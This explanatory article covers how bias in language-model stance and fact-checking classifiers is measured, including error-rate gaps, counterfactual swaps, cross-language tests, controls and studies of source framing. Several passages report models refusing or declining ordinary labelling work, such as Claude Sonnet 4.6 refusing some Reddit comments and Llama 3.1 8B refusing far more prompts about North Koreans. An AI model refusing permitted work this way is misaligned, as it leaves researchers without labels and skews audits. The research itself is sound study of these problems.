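# Bias in language models that judge stance and misinformation: sources, viewpoints, topics and languages

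## What do stance and misinformation classifiers do, and when is one biased?

Stance detection means working out from a text whether its author is for something, against it or neutral. Related classifiers label how people respond to a rumour, decide whether evidence supports a claim, or rate how trustworthy a source is. Researchers have built such classifiers since the early 2010s, and much of this work is now done by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

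Social scientists use stance and misinformation classifiers to label more text than a team could read. *Disagreement is Disappearing on U.S. Cable Debate Shows* (2025) used a model to label 2.13 million exchanges between hosts and guests as agreement, disagreement or neutral. Moderators need to distinguish posts that spread a false story from posts that correct it. On X, people ask an assistant directly whether a claim is true. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, reported in early 2026 that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on the platform. Automated writers also produced about 18% of the "helpful" notes in Community Notes, X's crowdsourced fact-checking programme.

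A stray mistake does little harm in such uses, but mistakes that always lean the same way do more because they don't average out. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about the Israel–Gaza war, used a language model to label the training examples for a second classifier. The model matched the human annotator on 87% of a sample, but the paper acknowledges that any political lean in its labels would have passed to the second classifier and then into the whole analysis.

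### Four kinds of judgement

A stance detection classifier receives a text and a target, which is the person, policy or claim that the stance is about. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary". The sentence has a negative tone, but its stance is "for" when the target is the policy and would be "against" if the target were the policy's opponents.

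*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses "neutral" for four kinds of text: those with no discernible stance, purely informational ones, ones about something else and ambiguous ones. Emotion alone does not count as a stance. Under the labelling rules in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026), someone who finds the immigration debate exhausting and asks for an explanation of it is neutral, but someone who asks to hear about "the climate hoax" has taken a side by using that phrase.

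Rumour stance is the position a reply takes on a story that nobody has yet confirmed. *SemEval-2017 Task 8* (Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from the 2014 siege of a Sydney café, where one post reported ISIS flags on display inside. A reply that read "not ISIS flags" was rejecting the rumour, one that asked how the poster knew was questioning it, and one that only linked to more news was commenting. A reply that agreed would have been confirming. People also find these labels hard to assign, and the annotators agreed on only 63.7% of cases overall. In the later dataset *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025), which contains 7,516 pairs of posts and replies in nine languages, questioning makes up just 4.6% of the labels.

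Claim verification is the task of judging whether evidence supports a claim. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims written by altering sentences from Wikipedia, each labelled as supported, refuted or not enough evidence. *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) uses 4,568 real claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had investigated, and adds a verdict for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence. The paper gives the example of a claim that half of a population group had received a vaccine by 1 February. If the evidence shows that 33% had received it by 31 January, the claim is very probably wrong, although no document directly contradicts it.

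Verification and stance detection overlap. *A Survey on Stance Detection for Mis- and Disinformation Identification* (Hardalov, Arora and colleagues, 2021) points out that a verdict can itself be a stance label, one that records the stance of the evidence toward a claim instead of an author's stance. Other systems combine the stances of many documents or users into a verdict, so bias in the stance labels carries over to the verdict.

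A fourth judgement is whether a source is reliable. For example, a model may have to judge a news site's reporting when given the site's name. Some fact-checking systems label each piece of evidence "high trust" or "low trust" before the model reads it. These labels are source cues, as are author names and web domains. A source cue gives the model information about where a text comes from without adding to what the text states.

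### Fine-tuned and prompted classifiers

Nearly all of these systems start from a base model, which has learned to predict words across a very large body of text. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training. They train it on examples of good answers and reward the answers they prefer, which also teaches it what to refuse. A political lean in the assistant can come from either stage, and finding out which requires testing the base model separately.

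A fine-tuned classifier is usually a small model, such as BERT (2018) or RoBERTa (2019), that developers train further on hand-labelled examples until it reliably outputs the right label. A prompted classifier is a general language model given an instruction. For example, in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) defined the task in one sentence, supplied the target and the post, and asked for a single word, FAVOR or AGAINST. Llama 3 often gave a neutral answer, which the instruction did not offer.

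Fine-tuning needs labelled examples, and most languages have few. A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets. Hausa is low-resource even though tens of millions of people speak it. Li and colleagues, who made SCRum-9, count German and Hindi as high-resource. But data for a particular task can be scarce even in a major language. When Li and colleagues searched for fact-checked posts, they found 15,734 in English and 59 in Russian.

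The usual score for both kinds of system is macro-F1. For each label, count the true positives (TP, texts that correctly received it), the false positives (FP, texts that wrongly received it) and the false negatives (FN, texts that should have received it and did not). Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

and macro-F1 is the plain average over the labels. Suppose that 90 of 100 posts are neutral, five are for and five against. A classifier that answers "neutral" every time is 90% accurate. Its F1 is 0.95 for neutral and zero for the other two labels, so its macro-F1 is 0.32.

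A stance classifier's score depends on which labels are included in the average. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in Arabic stance detection that ranked entries only on the "for" and "against" labels. On posts about women driving, the winning system scored 0.90 by that measure, but 0.66 when posts with no stance were also counted. Many of the systems had learned to assign a stance to headlines and factual reports that expressed none.

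For years, fine-tuned models performed better wherever labelled data existed, but tests of newer models give mixed results. Li and colleagues ran their tests in September 2026. In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether classifiers could tell if 900 Reddit comments on three pieces of misinformation passed the claim on, corrected it or did neither.

| Test (macro-F1, out of 100) | Best fine-tuned model | Best prompted general model | Source |
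|---|---|---|---|
| English texts, many topics | Qwen2.5-7B: 79.9 | GPT-5.6: 78.1 | Li and colleagues |
| Chinese conversations, new topics | Qwen2.5-7B: 60.9 | GPT-5.6: 73.6 | Li and colleagues |
| Reddit replies to misinformation | RoBERTa: 62 | Claude Haiku 4.5: 50 | Lee and colleagues |

A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning helps when the test resembles the training data. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on other comments about the same three claims, while the Chinese test used only targets absent from training. The Arabic competition also tested on new targets, and systems built on large language models took the top places. The Reddit result may also be out of date, because newer models have replaced all the commercial ones in that comparison.

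Larger models do not always give better verdicts. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave two models from the same family the same evidence on 300 AVeriTeC claims. The 9-billion-parameter model judged 186 claims correctly, while the 27-billion-parameter model judged 156 correctly. The larger model declined to decide far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide.

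### The text's stance, the model's stance and the truth

One claim in the Reddit test was that a single billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, rates it false. Suppose someone replies, "Two people own the water and I get a fine for rinsing my car. Lovely."

The comment bitterly supports the claim, so a stance classifier should label it "for". The claim is false, and a chatbot asked about the water would probably say the story is wrong, but neither fact should affect the label.

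A model's judgment of whether a claim is true can distort its stance label. "Lovely" is sarcastic, but the sarcasm could be aimed at the couple or at people who believe the story. If the model has learned to treat the story as false, it is more likely to choose the second reading and label the text "against". It may also answer "against" simply because the claim is untrue. In both cases, the classifier misses support for claims the model treats as false. If those claims come more often from one political camp, the classifier will miss support from that camp more often.

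Lee and colleagues found that prompted models miss comments that pass on a false claim. On these comments, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.52, while no prompted model with balanced results got above 0.34. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 0.17 when the labels were generic, and refused to label some comments. The team attributes this to safety training. But part of the gap could arise because belief is harder for any reader to spot. People who correct a rumour tend to cite evidence, while people who believe one seldom say so.

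Experiments on other tasks better isolate the effect of a model's own beliefs on its judgments. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave models a question, an official answer and a candidate's answer, and asked only whether the two answers agreed. Then they replaced the official answer with a wrong one. On science questions, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it marked down candidates who agreed with the official answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%.

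In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) still found this problem in GPT-5.2. They told the model to answer only from a passage, but it scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its own knowledge in an implausible way. Neither experiment used stance labels, so it is unclear how far the effect applies to judging a Reddit comment.

Researchers can also ask for the two stances separately. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (a different paper from the Reddit study of that name), Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models first name the position in a politician's post and then state their own. Across 4,600 posts from 23 countries, most models tended to support posts from Ukrainian political groups and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. This shows a political leaning in the models' own stances, but not that they misread the posts, because a model could in principle oppose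 every post from one party and still label all of them correctly.

### Three meanings of "biased"

A classifier can be called biased if its error rates differ between groups. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 supportive posts in Standard American English but only 70 of 100 in African American English. This 20-point difference in the share of supportive posts found is its equal opportunity gap. Dubreuil and colleagues ran this kind of test on GPT-3.5 and four open models from the same period, all now outdated, comparing posts by dialect and reading difficulty. The test requires a correct label for every post and a way to sort posts into groups. The study used an automatic detector to sort posts by dialect, and the detector sometimes makes mistakes.

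A classifier can also be called biased if its label changes when an irrelevant feature changes. A counterfactual swap tests for this by altering one feature, such as the named author, keeping the rest fixed and comparing the outputs. Su, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, swapped the trust labels on evidence. One claim was that mourners did not practise social distancing at the funeral of the civil rights leader John Lewis. A small model they had trained for fact-checking returned "supported", with a stated confidence of 0.95. When they changed the trust label on one facebook.com item from low to high, leaving the text of the evidence unchanged, the model returned "refuted", again with a stated confidence of 0.95.

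"Refuted" happens to be the correct verdict, so the accuracy score would have improved even though the model changed its verdict because of a tag. A swap test can detect this because it doesn't require the correct answer.

Judging bias requires deciding what is irrelevant, and for sources that is contestable. Su and colleagues hold that a trust label should affect how confident the model is and whether it looks for more evidence, but that the evidence should determine the verdict. They concede that other rules are defensible, such as declining to decide when only low-trust sources are available.

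Bias can also mean systematic departure from an outside standard, so whether a classifier counts as biased depends on who sets that standard. For claims, it is usually set by professional fact-checkers, journalists who investigate public statements and publish a verdict with their evidence. PolitiFact, which the Poynter Institute for Media Studies runs, uses a six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire. For outlets, the standard is usually set by a rating service. The company NewsGuard scores news sites out of 100 on criteria such as whether they correct their errors. The website Media Bias/Fact Check places outlets on a left–right scale and rates how factual their reporting is.

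A model that agrees closely with PolitiFact is unbiased by PolitiFact's standard, but a critic who thinks PolitiFact leans left will take the same agreement as evidence that the model does too. No further experiment on the model will settle that argument. A second standard with different politics behind it can help, as can a swap test, which doesn't need either standard.

Fact-checkers also choose which claims to check. Schlichtkrull and colleagues note that journalists tend to pick false or misleading ones, which is why 62% of the claims in the AVeriTeC test set are refuted. A model that tends to answer "refuted" does well on such a set but would do badly on ordinary news. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports that some test sets also contain enough wrong labels that these alone could explain a gap of up to about five accuracy points between two systems.

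## How is a bias told apart from ordinary error?

Every stance or fact-checking model makes mistakes, and in any batch of texts the error rate will be higher for some groups than for others. An auditor has to work out whether the errors are linked to something like the author's party or dialect more closely than chance, hard texts and faulty labels would explain. There are four main ways to do this: comparing groups of real posts, two versions of the same post, the same claim in two languages, or the model's ratings with somebody else's.

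### Comparing error rates between groups

The auditor takes real posts with known stances, sorts them into groups, runs the classifier and compares its errors. Write y for the correct label, ŷ for the classifier's label and s for the group, and let 1 stand for the label of interest, here "against". P(A | B) means the share of B cases in which A holds. For groups a and b:

Equal opportunity gap = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = a) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = b)

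Demographic parity gap = P(ŷ = 1 | s = a) − P(ŷ = 1 | s = b)

Predictive parity gap = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = a) − P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, s = b)

The equal opportunity gap counts only posts that really are "against". Demographic parity compares how often the classifier gives that label, whether or not it is correct, and predictive parity compares how often the label is correct when given. Dubreuil and colleagues computed all three in their test of dialect and reading difficulty, though they call the demographic parity gap "disparate impact".

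In an invented example, a classifier is tested on 200 "against" posts from each of two groups. It labels 150 correctly in group A and 120 in group B, so the equal opportunity gap is 150/200 − 120/200 = 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

A second, hypothetical classifier treats both groups alike. In each group, it correctly labels 75% of "against" posts and mislabels 10% of all other posts as "against". Each group has 400 posts, but half of group A's posts oppose the target, compared with a quarter of group B's.

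| Invented example | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that are "against" | 200 of 400 | 100 of 400 | |
| Correct "against" labels | 150 | 75 | |
| Wrong "against" labels | 20 | 30 | |
| Share of "against" posts found (equal opportunity) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0 |
| Share of all posts labelled "against" (demographic parity) | 0.425 | 0.263 | 0.16 |
| Share of "against" labels that are right (predictive parity) | 0.882 | 0.714 | 0.17 |

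The demographic parity gap exists only because group A opposes the target more often, so an auditor who reported that gap alone would wrongly call the classifier biased. Predictive parity also fails, because group B has fewer "against" posts to find and more other posts that the classifier can mislabel as "against".

Groups of people differ in what they oppose, so the equal opportunity gap is the better starting point for stance. But it needs to be computed separately for the "for" and "against" labels, as Dubreuil and colleagues did. A classifier that labels one group's posts "against" too readily will find more of that group's "against" posts but miss more of its supportive ones, and the gap for "against" alone would show only the first effect.

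This design is weak because real groups differ in many ways at once. If group B is more sarcastic, the classifier's errors may come from the sarcasm rather than the group. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, studied this problem with MNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which one sentence may contradict the other. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears, but a model trained on the data may or may not use that pattern. To find out, Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model edit such patterns out of the text while preserving the meaning, and measured whether the classifier's prediction shifted. Of ten suspicious patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six, although both had trained on the same examples.

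### The counterfactual swap

Edits like these are the basis of the counterfactual swap. For N texts xᵢ, each with an edited twin xᵢ′, and a classifier f:

Flip rate = (1/N) × Σ 1[f(xᵢ) ≠ f(xᵢ′)]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the two labels differ and 0 when they match. If a new author name changes the label on 30 of 400 posts, the flip rate is 7.5%. Sarcasm or topic can't explain these changes, because both versions of each post share them.

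Language models also give different answers to identical input. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same invented patient cases ten times each and compared its medical decisions. Two runs on the same case produced different decisions 8.7% of the time. Across six models, the figure ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off the deliberate randomness in how models answer removed the differences in three of the four models they ran on their own machines, but a model they reached through a company's servers still gave different decisions on the same case.

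They also worked out what this does to a flip rate. Suppose a model answers "against" with probability p under one author's name and q under another's. If the auditor runs each version once, the expected flip rate is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)²

Half the part in square brackets is how often two runs with the same name give different answers, averaged over the two names. The author's effect enters only as the square of the difference between p and q. If p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, runs with the same name differ 49% of the time, and the ten-point difference between authors raises the flip rate to only 50%. A flip rate close to the rate for runs with the same name is therefore poor evidence that the model is fair.

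The direction of the flips is more informative. Noise is enough to explain 100 changed labels if 50 go each way, but not if 80 move towards "against" when the author is a Republican. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes/no data, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven arising by chance. It can miss a bias that runs in opposite directions on different topics.

Flip rates also miss shifts too small to change the label. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Making the person a woman consistently lowered the model's score for "professor", yet the flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a harmless paraphrase. Auditors should use a model's probabilities where they are available, though many commercial models don't expose them.

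Swapping a detail such as the author line shows little about how much the effect matters in practice, because a model might react strongly to a line that real posts rarely contain.

### Parallel claims across languages

An auditor can also use parallel claims, expressing the same claim in several languages and comparing the verdicts. This resembles a swap that changes the language, but translation also changes the wording, the length and the way the model splits the text into pieces, so a different verdict in Hindi could come from the language itself or from the translation.

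*Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) took more care than most studies to tell bias apart from ordinary error. It measured social stereotypes, not verdicts, but its method carries over. Kumar took 362 English items, each with a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped ending, and had them machine-translated into seven languages. Kumar then recorded which ending was more likely under each of ten small open models from 2022 to 2024, and compared every translated item with its English original. To measure the effect of rewording alone, Kumar also translated the English items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back.

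The average stereotype score was lower than in English in all 70 combinations of model and language. Averaged over the models, the scores for Hindi, Korean and Swahili fell clearly further than the score for reworded English, but the score for Spanish did not.

Kumar's item-by-item comparison suggests that the models are not fairer in Hindi, even though their average lean is smaller there. If a model had the same leanings in another language, only weaker, the items with the strongest lean in English would still lean the most after translation. Mostly they didn't. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at only 0.23 with its score after translation. The translated scores were also as far from neutral as the English ones, but the models leaned on different items and in different directions, so more of the leans cancelled out in the average.

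Similarly, a fact-checking model might label 60% of claims "refuted" in both English and Hindi but apply the label to different claims in each language. Comparing overall rates would not reveal this difference.

Translation can also make an item unusable. Kumar removed 37 items whose two endings became identical in translation, mostly because the target language doesn't mark gender on pronouns. Among the remaining items, the faithful translations fell 0.018 below reworded English, compared with 0.020 for the full set, so bad translation was not the main cause of the drop. But when Kumar looked at the faithful translations in each language separately, only the drop in Hindi remained clear.

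### Comparison with outside ratings

In the fourth design, the auditor asks the model to rate outlets or claims, compares its answers with those of NewsGuard, PolitiFact or another outside standard, and checks whether the disagreements favor one side. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model scores every outlet ten points below NewsGuard. It is harsh but favors neither side. A model that scores left-leaning outlets five points above NewsGuard and right-leaning ones five points below is closer to NewsGuard on each outlet, but it favors the left.

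Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, compared two standards for measuring political opinions. They took 89 statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, and from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have run for decades. They then collected 88,110 responses from eleven models, all now long out of date: the newest was a version of GPT-3.5 from January 2024. For the statements belonging to each political side, they calculated

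side score = (agree − disagree) / (agree + disagree + neutral)

and then took half the difference between the right's score and the left's. The result runs from −1 for a model entirely on the left to +1 for one entirely on the right. Each statement also appeared in a politically reversed version, so a model that agreed with everything would score zero.

The size of the lean depended on the questionnaire. GPT-3.5 scored further left on the quiz than on the survey, and the two ranked the models differently, with a rank correlation of 0.6 on cultural questions and 0.71 on economic ones (identical orders would give 1). Wording explains some of this. GPT-3.5 agreed with a quiz item, counted as right-wing, that people who refuse to work shouldn't expect society's support, and with a survey item, counted as left-wing, that government should do more to provide for everyone.

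The overall direction was more consistent. No model scored clearly on the right, and the assistants scored to the left of their base models. Such a finding deserves more confidence than any single model's score, though two questionnaires from similar authors could share a slant.

### Controls, and the false findings they prevent

Any of these designs can produce convincing evidence of a bias that doesn't exist, so careful auditors add controls. *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), an audit of speaker cues, combines several of them.

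**Balanced samples** keep a difference in the mix of posts from being mistaken for a difference in treatment, as happened in the demographic parity example. Dubreuil and colleagues had 20,575 posts in Standard American English and 339 in African American English. They cut the larger group to 339, kept the share of supportive posts equal, and averaged their results over 1,000 random draws. The drawback is a small sample, since all 1,000 draws used the same 339 posts in African American English, spread over three politicians.

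**A noise floor**, the rate at which a model changes its answers when questions are only reworded, keeps an auditor from mistaking instability for bias. When Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender in medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025, changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time, and the two rates were statistically indistinguishable.

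The change that preserves meaning has to be about as large as the one that alters it. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer more often when a paraphrase replaced more words, with the rate on one question rising from 6% to 14%. Rerunning the unchanged text is also too weak a comparison. In the study's medical tests, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the noise from rerunning, but 12 of those 14 disappeared when paraphrases were used as the comparison.

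For author profiles, a meaningless detail is easier to find as a control than a good paraphrase. AlDahoul and Zaki used star signs and favourite colours. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) used the placebo word "standing". In a selection task with five models, adding "Black" changed the average F1 by 0.102, while adding "standing" changed it by −0.008. Inserting a word therefore can't by itself explain the effect of "Black".

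**A positive control** guards against the opposite mistake of declaring a model fair because the test was too insensitive to detect bias. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The answer flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger, so their method could detect a gender effect when there was one. For stance, the auditor could change "I support the ban" to "I oppose the ban" and check that the label changes too.

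To find how small an effect this version of the test can detect, Kumar added artificial shifts of known size to the reworded English scores. The test detected a shift of 0.06 in 94% of runs, but a shift of 0.02 in only 19%. Most of the real differences between languages were smaller than 0.03. Detecting a shift of 0.02 reliably would take about 850 items per language, and few low-resource languages have that many.

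**A minimum of discernment** keeps guesswork out of the results. Discernment is how well a model separates true claims from false ones, and stance tests need an equivalent check on accuracy. A model that calls every claim false would pass a swap test as perfectly fair, because its verdict never changes with the author's name. Weak models can also look heavily biased. In the study by Dubreuil and colleagues, Falcon had the largest average gap by reading difficulty, at 0.20, but its F1 on those posts was about 0.5, roughly what random guessing would achieve. It tended to read simply written posts as supportive whichever politician they concerned, a crude rule that a model might use if it couldn't follow the argument. AlDahoul and Zaki had to exclude five of the eleven models and sizes they tried because each failed a check of this kind.

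**Paired confidence intervals** help researchers avoid mistaking a chance gap for a bias. A 95% confidence interval is, loosely, the range of true gaps that fit the data. With 200 posts in each group, the interval for the invented gap of 0.15 runs from about 0.06 to 0.24. With 15 of 20 posts recognised in one group and 12 of 20 in the other, the gap is still 0.15, but the interval runs from −0.14 to 0.44, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

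In a swap or translation test, the calculation should use the difference within each pair, because some posts are much harder than others and pairing removes that variation. The auditor should also be wary of treating models as independent observations. Kumar's ten models were all given the same translations, so one odd translation could shift all ten results in the same direction. Kumar therefore averaged each item's results across the models and treated each item as one observation.

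**Correction for many comparisons** reduces the false alarms that arise when an auditor tests many groups, topics and models. At the usual 5% threshold, 120 tests of effects that don't exist will produce six "significant" results on average. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. When Yang and colleagues reran an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical advice, they applied this correction in batches of twelve tests, which lowered the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.004. Five of the 120 tests remained significant, all of them for one change of style on the smaller model and none for gender. Kumar used a less strict method that limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%, and 28 of the 70 drops remained significant.

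Statistical corrections can't account for tests that an auditor ran but didn't report. An audit involves dozens of choices, such as which prompt to use, where to draw the line between groups and which fairness measure to report, and someone who tries enough combinations can find an apparent bias even where none exists. Auditors can prevent this by **fixing their rules before they see the data**. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, registered the plan for 7,500 conversations in advance, and AlDahoul and Zaki wrote down and dated their decision rules before each run. When auditors don't know what to look for, they can search one part of the data and keep only the patterns that reappear in another part, as Ravuru and Srivastava did.

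### When the measuring instrument misleads

An audit can have all these controls and still go wrong because of how it collects and scores the model's answers.

Forcing a model to choose can create a preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) offered 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends" when asking about their values. They chose one of these two options in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Without them, the models would have had to pick a side each time. The form of the question also matters. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), rewriting a neutral A-or-B question in English as a yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%. Faulborn and colleagues found that demanding a number from 1 to 5 shifted a model's political position far more than rephrasing the request did, and in no consistent direction.

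*The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that the left lean in many earlier studies may come from the format, since a quiz without a balanced option can't show that a model is balanced. This argument is stronger for chatbots, which usually answer at length, than for stance detection, where the model always has to pick a label. A lean that appears only when the model must choose will still affect those labels.

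Free-text answers are closer to ordinary use, but a person or model has to sort them into categories. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Mistral-7B had the highest stereotype score of the models tested (16.4%) when it picked from fixed options and the lowest (1.4%) when it answered freely. Some of that drop may be a sorting error, because Qwen2.5-32B, the model that categorized the free answers, put too many of them under "unknown".

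Missing answers distort the comparison more than forced ones. In the first invented example, the classifier failed to recognise 80 "against" posts in group B. If it called 60 of them neutral and the auditor drops neutral answers as invalid, group B's score becomes 120 of 140, or 0.86, and the gap reverses because group A's score is 0.75. Such omissions can be large in practice. Dubreuil and colleagues, whose prompt offered no neutral option, left neutral answers out of the F1 score. On one set of posts about Trump and Biden, this excluded 66% of Mistral's answers and 64% of Llama's.

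Refusals cause the same problem. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small open models about everyday dealings, such as renting out a room, with Americans and North Koreans who had a mental health condition. Two of the models never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. Bias audits commonly discard refusals before scoring, which would have left this difference out of the results.

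Putting the refusals back didn't help, because the scoring tools mostly scored polite refusals as unbiased, so the group that Llama refused more often looked better treated than before. One word list showed a larger gap, but only because it contained "can" and the software had split "can't" in two. The filter was also sensitive to punctuation. On a second set of prompts, Llama wrote some of its refusals with a curly apostrophe, and a filter that matched only straight apostrophes would have put the ratio at 1.15 instead of 1.76.

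Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score. Timoneda did something similar and found that, on abortion, Claude took a position 35% of the time with strongly conservative users and almost never with anyone else. A score based only on answers would have missed this difference. Refusals are sometimes too rare to matter much. They made up 0.9% of 146,350 outputs in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Swedish election issues that labeled refusals separately.

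A model may also ignore the definitions it is given. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested this with three sets of political texts and the codebooks that define their categories. They shuffled the definitions, so that the description of a rally might appear under the name "march". A model that follows the codebook should then label a rally "march", while one that relies on the usual meanings of the label names will still label it "rally".

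| Texts | Followed the new definition | Kept the original label |
|---|---|---|
| US protest reports | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

These results are for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The rest of its answers were mostly some third label. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model about a year newer, also kept the original label more often on all three sets. Fine-tuning raised accuracy under the normal codebook, but it also made the two fine-tuned models stick to the original labels more, by 5 to 29 percentage points. Changing the labels on worked examples in the prompt to match the new definitions was much more effective.

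Stance labels are everyday words too, so a model may apply its own meaning instead of the one it is given. It might still respect a subtle definition even if it ignores a request as strange as calling a rally a "march". Li and colleagues, for example, count a text about a different subject as "neutral". A model that uses its own idea of neutrality will make errors wherever the two definitions differ. If one side's posts go off topic more often, those errors will look like political bias.

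The last weak point is the use of one model to score another. Faulborn and colleagues wanted free-text answers, so they needed a way to judge whether each of tens of thousands of responses agreed with its statement. They first tried a ready-made tool that Feng and colleagues had used in a 2023 political audit. The tool was BART, a 2019 language model, fine-tuned on the MNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and it had not been trained to recognise political stance.

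Two of the researchers labelled 264 responses by hand and compared their labels with those of the ready-made classifier, which performed so badly that they dropped it. They then labelled another 1,320 responses, fine-tuned a classifier on them and kept only labels with at least 90% confidence. On the first 264 responses, the fine-tuned classifier's macro-F1 was 0.93, about twice that of the ready-made one, and it retained about five times as many responses.

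The confidence rule used with the replacement classifier discarded about a third of all the data, and the 0.93 figure describes only the responses that remained. If models hedge more on some topics than on others, the discarded responses won't be a random sample. The classifier also leaned slightly towards "disagree", but this matters less because an equal excess of disagreement on left-wing and right-wing statements cancels out in the final score.

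Many recent audits use a large language model as the judge, without fine-tuning. These newer judges interpret text far better than BART, but they can still disagree about whether bias rose or fell. In *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing*, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored the same outputs for changes in bias after the researchers added a race or gender to the prompt. In eight of 40 settings, one judge's scores showed an increase in bias and the other's showed a decrease. Timoneda also used two judges from different developers, but checked them against human coding, which gives some basis for choosing between their scores when they disagree.

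## Does it matter who is said to be speaking?

The main experiments on this question keep the text the same and change the speaker's nationality, party, gender or occupation. In each experiment, this changed some models' answers, but the effects range from under one percentage point to a quarter of the rating scale, and the largest come from a task other than stance detection.

### Nationality

Germani and Spitale (2025) tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025 in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, the final version of which appeared in *Science Advances*. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 2, Mistral Large and DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model also known as R1. The researchers first asked each model for "the right position to hold" on 24 topics, such as mask-wearing in a pandemic, renewable energy and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each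 model wrote 50 short statements per topic, for a total of 4,800.

Every model then rated its agreement with every statement, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), and added a short explanation. It did this under ten conditions. One gave no source, and the others attributed the statement to a person of unstated nationality, a person from China, France or the US, an unnamed language model, or one of the four models by name. The four models produced 192,000 ratings in total.

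When no source was named, average agreement was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written the statements. The main exception was the topic of Taiwan, on which DeepSeek's average agreement with Grok 2's statements was 56%.

Attributing the statements to "a person from China" lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's agreement fell by 6.18 points across all topics and by 24.43 on international politics, which covered Taiwan and the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. On those three topics, Grok 2's agreement fell by 14.22 points, Mistral's by 4.51 and o3-mini's by 2.64. Mistral's drop was not statistically significant. However, the test treated the two sets of ratings as unrelated even though they covered the same statements, which made it less sensitive than a paired test. The Chinese label had no visible effect on environmental topics.

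Some individual ratings collapsed. These are examples that Germani and Spitale picked out, so they are not typical:

| Statement in favour of | Rated by | Written by "a person" | Written by a person from a named country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan's independence | DeepSeek | 85% | 0% (China) |
| Ukraine's side in the war | DeepSeek | 95% | 15% (China) |
| A free press | DeepSeek | 95% | 20% (China) |
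| Universal public healthcare | Grok 2 | 95% | 0% (US) |

DeepSeek's explanation for the zero on Taiwan was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, Beijing's position that Taiwan is part of China. Grok 2's explanation was that the healthcare proposal didn't match the American system. Germani and Spitale infer that the models expect people to share their government's view and mark down statements that depart from it. That would also explain why the Chinese label slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement on Gaza, by 1.17 points, while the American label lowered it by 1.47.

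If this is right, the paper's name for the effect, "anti-Chinese bias", is only partly accurate. The statements gave the models' own positions, and many of those on Taiwan and Ukraine conflicted with Beijing's. The same label might have raised the ratings of statements defending Beijing.

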